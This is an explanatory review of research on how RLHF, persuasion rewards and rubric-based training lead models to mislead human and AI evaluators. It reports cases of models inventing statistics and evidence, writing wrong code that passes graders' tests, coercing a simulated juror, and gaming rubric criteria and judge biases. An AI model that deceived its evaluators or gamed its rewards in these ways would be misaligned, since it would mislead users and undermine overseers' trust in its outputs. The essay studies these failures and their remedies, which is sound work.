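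Repetition seems to make both true and false statements more believable, since its effect didn't differ significantly between them. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) found in *The illusory certainty* that people also feel more confident in their judgments of repeated statements, whether or not the statements are true.

What people did when they first saw a statement made a large difference.

| Condition at first exposure | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
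|---|---|
| Just reading or listening | 0.47 |
| A task unrelated to truth, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Any indication that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The last figure means that people who had been told a statement was false later rated it as less true than a new statement. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. These comparisons come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. The benefit of judging truth at the start may not last, since Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it was gone after about two days.

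This suggests asking chatbot raters whether each claim is true before asking which answer they prefer. But the evidence is indirect, because these experiments studied repetition, while raters usually see an answer once, and a well-written sentence may not have the same effect as a familiar one. The results apply more directly to a misconception a rater has already read many times, or to a claim a chatbot keeps repeating to the same user.

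Researchers also disagree about why repetition makes statements seem true. The standard account is that people mistake ease of processing for a sign of truth. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between related ideas in memory, so that the statement fits into a more coherent network. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate the mechanisms and found several, including easier reading and a general bias towards answering "true".

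### When the cues are useful

Relying on fluency or coherence can be reasonable. Nguyen points out that people often find a subject easy because they have a lot of experience with it, and that experience also makes them more accurate. Marshall and Meins note that judging by resemblance is often useful in everyday life, as when we assume someone in a police uniform is a police officer.

How much to trust familiarity depends on where it comes from. Nguyen describes an analysis in which Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded that fluency is a good cue to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. Suppose a statement feels familiar only because it is in circulation. If 80% of the statements in circulation are true, a familiar one has an 80% chance of being true, and trusting it is reasonable. If someone floods the same channels with false statements until only 30%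 are true, a familiar statement feels just as familiar but has only a 30% chance of being true.

People can adjust when a cue such as fluency stops indicating truth. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned to associate fluency with false statements, and the usual effect of repetition reversed. But people can learn this only if they find out which statements were false. Nguyen gives the example of bridge-building, where people discover that a theory is bad when bridges fall down. Moral questions have no such test, and few people can check a claim about climate science for themselves. A programmer who trusts a fluent but wrong answer may discover the error when the program crashes, but someone who asked for an explanation of inflation may never learn that it was wrong.

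## Experiments on answers that seem right and are wrong

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

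OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

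People who read a chatbot's answer have a restricted view too, because they have limited time and often don't know the subject. Later experiments measured how often people and AI judges accept wrong answers, and whether training makes this more common.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test on language models, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write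 tests and run it. The study took 150 hours of human work.

The team compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument and one on Arena votes. For the programming task, it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

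| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were correct barely more often than before. The last row covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions were hard. The paper's main figures, increases of 24% for reading and 18% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both tasks.

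The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also earned $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was convincing. In one case the trained model invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, a sign of error that readers can detect without consulting the passage. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot.

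The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried. Its code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the original model's, which passed 58.3%.

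Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

A method that looks inside the network did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A similar method had earlier worked almost perfectly at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared.

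### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this study but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each passage off after roughly 480 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

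The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. As a result, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so there was little to reward besides how good the argument sounded. When the critics reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

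They then switched to a newer model that can read longer texts, gave the full passage to both models, and had the model argue before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (the appendix says from 36% to 70%). When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

The rerun covers only one of the three settings, and the critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

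*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that many companies also shorten texts because they lack computing power, and says it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard practice.

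The dispute doesn't change the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. It does weaken the claim that ordinary preference training has this effect. The corrected run also suggests that the effect depends on whether right answers can be told apart from wrong ones. With the passage available, answering correctly became the better way to earn reward, much as the white lines made a real grasp look different from a false one.

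The critics accept that optimizing for feedback can reward misleading people. Carroll also worked on the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' approval.

### Confident answers and missed errors

An answer's tone affects how correct it seems. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' quality, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

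The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings at 0.68, but good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone raises ratings. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although they admit that their checks aren't strictly unbiased.

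In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreadings of the user's request lowered it much less, so training on such scores would penalize a refusal more heavily than a false statement.

The same experiment included an attention check in which people saw an answer to a different question. They rightly marked it as irrelevant. They also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general opinion of an answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

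Asking people to judge whether a statement is true reduces the effect of repetition, but in these experiments tone still affected people's verdicts when they were judging factual errors directly. This limits what developers can gain by asking raters about truth. A rater who looks up each claim would be less influenced by tone, but each answer would cost much more to rate.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

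A good explanation can sway AI judges, even though they don't get tired or run out of time. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical image or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

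| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers was 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points lower when an explanation was present. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification, although the researchers tried 41 techniques, from threats to an "information-dense" style adapted from a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues. Arguments with more persuasive rhetoric also didn't mislead the judges more.

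The explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to say yes. Let *z* turn a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller percentages become negative. Then

$$\text{ability} = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{right rejected})$$

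$$\text{strictness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{right rejected})\right]$$

On the averages in the table, a plain justification raises ability only from 0.54 to 0.61, while it lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The paper's analysis of individual judges also shows a clear fall in average strictness and no clear change in ability. Overall accuracy falls by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judge was letting more errors through.

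Without explanations, these judges accept 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones, so a model trained on their verdicts could gain about 19 percentage points in acceptance by getting an answer right. It could gain almost 13 points by adding a plain justification to a wrong answer, which may be much easier to learn.

The content of the explanation mattered, not just its presence. Generic text that gave no specific support made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. So the judges were responding to text that fitted the answer, even when the image contradicted it.

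Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

The effect also varied widely between models. Open-source judges lost about 20 points on average, while two commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question themselves first, helped on average. But the instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's, so developers would have to test such instructions on the judge they use.

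### When the judge is right and the training still misleads

The errors described so far start when a judge makes a mistake. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that training can go wrong even when every judgment is truthful. A language world model describes in words what might happen after an action and gives each outcome a probability. A robot could use it to decide whether an action is too risky.

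The frequency of rare outcomes is hard to observe, so a developer might instead ask a judge which of two descriptions is more realistic. But these comparisons may not be enough to work out the frequencies. Suppose three outcomes happen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the judge always calls the more common one more realistic. The judge would make the same choices if the frequencies were 40%, 35% and 25%, so the developer could not distinguish the two cases however many comparisons they collected.

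The judge in the experiment used a more informative rule, picking whichever description was closer to what had happened. The results of these comparisons do depend on the frequencies, but the Bradley-Terry formula is the wrong way to infer the frequencies from them. The formula treats the model's probabilities as strengths, so an outcome twice as probable as another should win two comparisons in three.

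An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a robot pushes a cube that stops at the goal 80% of the time, 3 cm past it the other 20%, and never 1 cm short. Whenever the cube stops at the goal, "1 cm short" is closer to the truth than "3 cm past", so "1 cm short" wins that comparison 80% of the time even though it never happens. If each pair comes up equally often, the following probabilities fit the formula best.

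| Where the cube stops | True frequency | After Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 80% | 82% |
| 3 cm past the goal | 20% | 6% |
| 1 cm short of the goal | 0% | 12% |

In one experiment, a simulated arm pushed a cube past an object that it wasn't supposed to touch, with 12 possible outcomes. The researchers measured how often each outcome occurred by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and positioning error. They trained a small language model on such frequencies until its estimates of the danger were off by about 2.4 percentage points on layouts it hadn't seen. Bradley-Terry training then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced.

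More comparisons didn't fix this, because the misplaced probability is part of the formula's best fit. The researchers had calculated that fit before training, and it put about 38 points on outcomes that never occurred. When they trained the model on the same comparisons with a formula that accounted for the judge's rule, it put less than one point on those outcomes. That formula is hard to use in practice because a developer would have to know the rule people use to judge.

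The model still usually gave the highest probability to the most common outcome. Bradley-Terry training can therefore be good enough for choosing the best answer, as Sun and colleagues argue for reward models, even though its scores are unsafe to read as probabilities. In one case, the model estimated a 36.7% chance of an accident when the true chance was 20%. A safety limit chosen before this training wrongly blocked about 13% of pushes afterward, up from 1.7%.

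The loss from bad decisions came mostly from four physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that falls off the table and ends up on it. When the researchers removed these, the average loss almost disappeared, although about 29 points of probability still went to outcomes that hadn't occurred. The experiment used one small model and one simulated task. "Never occurred" also means only that an outcome didn't appear in the runs the researchers tried, and using about three times as many runs per push reduced the effect somewhat.

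### Rewarding a change of mind

Some developers want a model to be convincing, for example in sales or negotiation, and may reward it directly for changing someone's beliefs. In El and Zou's experiments on winning over an audience, most kinds of falsehood became somewhat more common. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of evidence to make false claims easier to count in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

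One experiment used 1,221 criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one the juror. The prosecutor had three turns and was supposed to use only the evidence listed for the case. After each turn, the juror stated how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the total increase in that likelihood.

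With a sceptical juror, who began at 10%, training roughly doubled the increase. The smaller prosecutor raised the juror's probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after. During training, invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six, and the number of different dishonest or coercive tactics per case grew by more than a quarter. The prosecutors also made more false claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

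Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. But the reward didn't distinguish them from inventing evidence or pressing the juror to "update your belief", so training could strengthen whichever method worked and was easiest to find.

The prosecutor models may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. The researchers asked them whether claims that the models had invented about the case were true. The longer a model had trained, the worse it was at recognizing the same claims as false, and it did worse still when asked in the middle of its argument to the juror.

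The team tried several remedies:

- Definitions of honest and dishonest tactics in the prompt reduced the dishonest ones by 6% to 14% before training, and fine-tuning on honest examples reduced them further. Both effects faded once training rewarded only the juror's change of mind. The models' written reasoning showed that they could identify the forbidden tactics, which they then used anyway.
- Teaching the models to detect invented evidence made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how often they used dishonest tactics.
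- A penalty of 0.3 for each kind of dishonest tactic worked best, reducing these tactics by more than half. The reduction was 72% for the smaller model when the researchers also gave it honest examples written by a stronger model.

The penalty made the models less persuasive because an honest argument could now earn more than a more convincing dishonest one. Suppose a prosecutor model invents evidence and pressures the juror, raising the probability of conviction from 10% to 96%. The model earns 0.86 and loses 0.6 in penalties, which leaves 0.26. An honest argument that raises the probability to only 60% earns 0.5. With the penalty, the models became only 26% to 49% more persuasive than at the start, depending on the model and whether it had seen the stronger model's examples.

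Dishonest uses of evidence were harder to reduce than coercion. One reason may be that the penalty is the same for one invented claim as for six.

The experiment used the same language model as both the juror and the auditor that flagged dishonest tactics, and the auditor's verdicts determined both the penalty and the final count. Some of the improvement could therefore come from tactics that this auditor fails to flag. No people served as jurors, so the experiment didn't measure how well invented evidence would persuade them.

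### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

If graders reward wrong answers because they can't check them, developers could train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving the same problem and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

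According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

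1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the most convincing wrong ones, go into the next verifier's training data.

The sneaky role is essential because it supplies wrong solutions that look right. A verifier that relies on a neat layout or a confident tone will soon be given a wrong solution with the same features, and will need another way to tell it from a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ask that the verifier accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject incorrect solutions from any similar model.

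Over the rounds of training, in which no people took part, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge correctly. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and far more of the helpful prover's were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

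The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The verifier's size matters too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to check. Even within the workable range, a new prover trained only to convince a verifier a thousandth its size could get wrong solutions accepted until the fourth round.

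*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, then learns to rewrite those solutions so that a weaker model can check them, without changing the answers. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check, and accuracy didn't fall. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work, so it is not yet clear that people benefit as they did in the earlier study.

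Rewriting a solution may hide how the first model reached it. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model was doing, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs problems with known answers, because both of the prover's roles and the verifier's training depend on knowing which solutions are correct. School mathematics provides such problems. For advice about a career or a relationship, someone would have to judge which advice is wrong before the sneaky prover's reward could be calculated.

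## Correcting for one cue, and what is rewarded instead

When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't train a checker on known mistakes, but they can still look for a cue that raises reward more than it should and correct for it. Most published corrections deal with length, and each one assumes something about how the cue relates to quality.

### Ways to stop rewarding a cue

One option is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more comparisons than shorter ones. This assumes that longer answers aren't better, which is false when the extra length comes from extra content. Balancing also adds no information about quality. After Singhal and colleagues balanced one dataset, their reward model predicted raters' choices barely better than chance.

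A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. This works only if the same deduction per token suits both a request for a date and a request for a full explanation.

Some reward models have two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained to be independent of it, and developers use only the second. Arena's style control makes a similar separation when it ranks finished models. The part of the score unrelated to length can still reflect confidence, flattery or any other cue, although it is assumed to reflect only quality.

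*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the simplified version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Training can give weight to an irrelevant cue because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because the cue tends to accompany real quality and is credited with some of its effect. Both problems remain with unlimited comparisons of the same kind, even if every label is correct.

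Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, and pick the winner of each at random. Suppose a model scores one of two tied answers 2 points higher because it is longer. The training penalty is 0.13 if the longer answer is labelled the winner and 2.13 if it isn't, for an average of 1.13. If the model scored them equally, the penalty would always be 0.69. Training therefore shrinks the gap, which it can only do by putting less weight on whatever differs between the two answers. The weight on quality doesn't change because the answers are equally good.

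*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes an experiment in which a small language model learned to recommend one of two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in the training data irrelevant details such as the street number nearly always pointed to the same hotel. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the irrelevant details pointed to the better hotel and 64% of the time when they pointed to the worse one. Adding ties, or pairs of equally good hotels, that differed widely in these details raised accuracy in the second case to 87% and left it unchanged in the first.

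Ties can reduce the weight of cues that nobody has thought of, if the tied answers happen to differ in them. But someone has to recognize that two answers are equally good. A reader of the post asked what happens if that person is also swayed by appearances, and the team agreed that tie training can't do better than the best judgment available.

A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), found that the most useful ties are those the model scores most unequally. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a similar hotel task with reversed details was 92.1%, versus 74.6% with 500 random ones. The researchers made these ties by swapping details they already knew to be irrelevant, so this experiment doesn't test the method on unknown cues.

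In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model's internal activity on 500 answers with and without formatting such as bold text and headings. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into many separate features, and switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. Across six reward models, this raised average accuracy from 46% to 54% when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but lowered it from 88% to 83% when the right answer did. Accuracy fell by one point when both answers had the same formatting.

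This method assumes that the features carry only information about formatting, which isn't always true. When the team switched off the same features in Tülu 3's reward model, a different model from the one they were found in, accuracy fell from 92% to 54% on pairs where the right answer had the better formatting.

### How the pressure moves to another cue

The SteerRM tests measure how reward models rank existing answers. In training, a language model writes new answers to score well under the corrected reward, and these may exploit a different cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is likely, because cues tend to occur together. For example, a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words. Answers without hedges sound more confident, and reward models often score confident answers higher.

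In an invented example, the target is quality alone, but the reward adds up quality, length and confidence. The correction is a penalty that exactly cancels the points for length.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Careful | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Before the correction, training favours the padded answer. Afterwards, length no longer increases the reward, as intended, but training favours the overconfident answer, which is worse than the padded one. Training does not favour the careful answer in either case, although it is the best of the three.

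The paper's formal condition compares a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. Let Δ*J* be the change in average true quality from the first model to the second, and Δ*ⱼ* the change in the average amount of some other cue *j*, where *j* is a cue that adds nothing to quality. Bias substitution has occurred if

$$\Delta J \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_j \ne 0 \text{ for at least one } j$$

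In the example, quality falls by 1 and confidence rises by 4. If quality had fallen while the other cues stayed the same, the paper's term for this would be overcorrection. A correction fully succeeds only if quality rises and the other cues do not change.

The researchers also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer in the set. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and benchmark results but different starting models. One ends in success, one in substitution, one in overcorrection, and one in higher quality with a shift to another cue. A developer has to examine what the models write after training to tell them apart. The proof shows that a benchmark can miss substitution, but it doesn't show that substitution is common.

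To look for it in practice, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty, repeating each run four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

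Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both. The increase in confidence may not have caused the additional wrong answers, though, because shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving less room for reasoning.

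Agreement with the user could also have replaced length as the rewarded cue. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly, which suggests that one cue doesn't always replace another when the two are correlated.

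The team also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length across many answers and subtracts it. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but this figure looked good partly because it combined different questions. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher.

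The researchers surveyed 30 published works on corrections. None reported enough to rule out substitution, and none measured the trained model's confidence. The corrections may still have worked, since twelve of the works showed that quality improved after training, but those twelve didn't check what happened to the other cues.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

Rubrics are meant to replace overall impressions with written criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. Two studies from 2026 examined how models exploit rewards based on rubrics.

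In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics. One AI judge supplied the reward, and three stronger models from different companies checked its verdicts at regular intervals. The table shows how many criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met but all three stronger models rejected.

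| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred something the answer hadn't stated, or when it discussed the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of the three types was similar.

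Even with the strong judge, training made the answers worse in other ways. The three checking models compared medical answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

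The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell slightly. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

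Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational because they didn't retrain the model with different weights. The imbalance also varies. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, "presence" criteria account for 76.1% of the weight.

### Quality, bias and noise in a judge's score

The second study, by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, splits a judge's score into three parts:

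$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is random error that varies from one verdict to the next, while bias consistently favours some feature of the answer. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to answers that praise themselves, and its random errors are typically one point in either direction. Averaged over 100 answers, the random errors shrink to about a tenth of a point, but the extra half point for self-praise remains. Training uses many thousands of verdicts, so it can pick up even a small bias. The study counts a rise in the bias part of the score as reward hacking when true quality stays flat or falls.

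Nobody can separate true quality from bias in an ordinary judge's score, so the researchers added a known bias by giving a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format, and self-praise. The researchers tested each one on two sets of tasks and used the score before the bonus as a stand-in for true quality.

A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn to exploit it in the time available. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

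The model began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began after 116 training steps for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and after 478 steps for self-praise, which was less common in them. Other runs showed the same tendency. If it holds generally, training first exploits the cues that usually accompany good work, and these are also the hardest to penalize without doing harm. Six runs are too few to be sure, and the score used to represent true quality came from an AI judge with its own biases.

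### Changing the rubric during training

If a rubric stays the same, a model can use the same trick at every training step. If one criterion is "well organized", the model can open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random selection of criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly.

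This adds noise to the scores but doesn't change, on average, which answers score higher. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers think this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but they present that as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the answers as training progressed. On science questions, this judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, although the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, which removed half the criteria at each step, the stronger judge's score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. On medical questions, the average score late in training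 was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it.

Dropout therefore slowed the decline without stopping it, and the training judge's score gave no sign of when to stop early.

Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently. Suppose two criteria both reward clear organization, and each has a 50% chance of removal. With independent removal, both are gone only 25% of the time, and a model can exploit at least one of them the other 75%. Removing them as a pair eliminates both 50% of the time.

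The researchers also tested a method that does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a model's current answers. Its late average on medical questions was 27.0%, lower than with no correction, possibly because answers differ most on the criteria that the model is just learning to exploit.

### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Language models now write many rubrics, and the criteria can be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where the supplied documents don't support the conclusion the question asks for. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents gave no such figure and reported no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model awarded points for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the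 drug had no chance of working. An answer designed to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents didn't allow an estimate scored 36.

In each test, one model wrote a rubric, and a second model read it and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A judge then used the rubric to compare that answer with an honest one. The rubric failed if the second model's answer went beyond the evidence, according to another model, and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

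Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence did and didn't support never failed on those 45. Simply telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

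On the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which model decided whether an answer went beyond the evidence. The test is harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because the model writing the dishonest answer can read the rubric. In training, a model usually has to discover a rubric's weaknesses by trial and error.

### Whether enough corrections reach the target

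Each correction may remove some error, so that enough corrections would bring the reward close to the target. Or each may only move the error to a cue that nobody has corrected yet.

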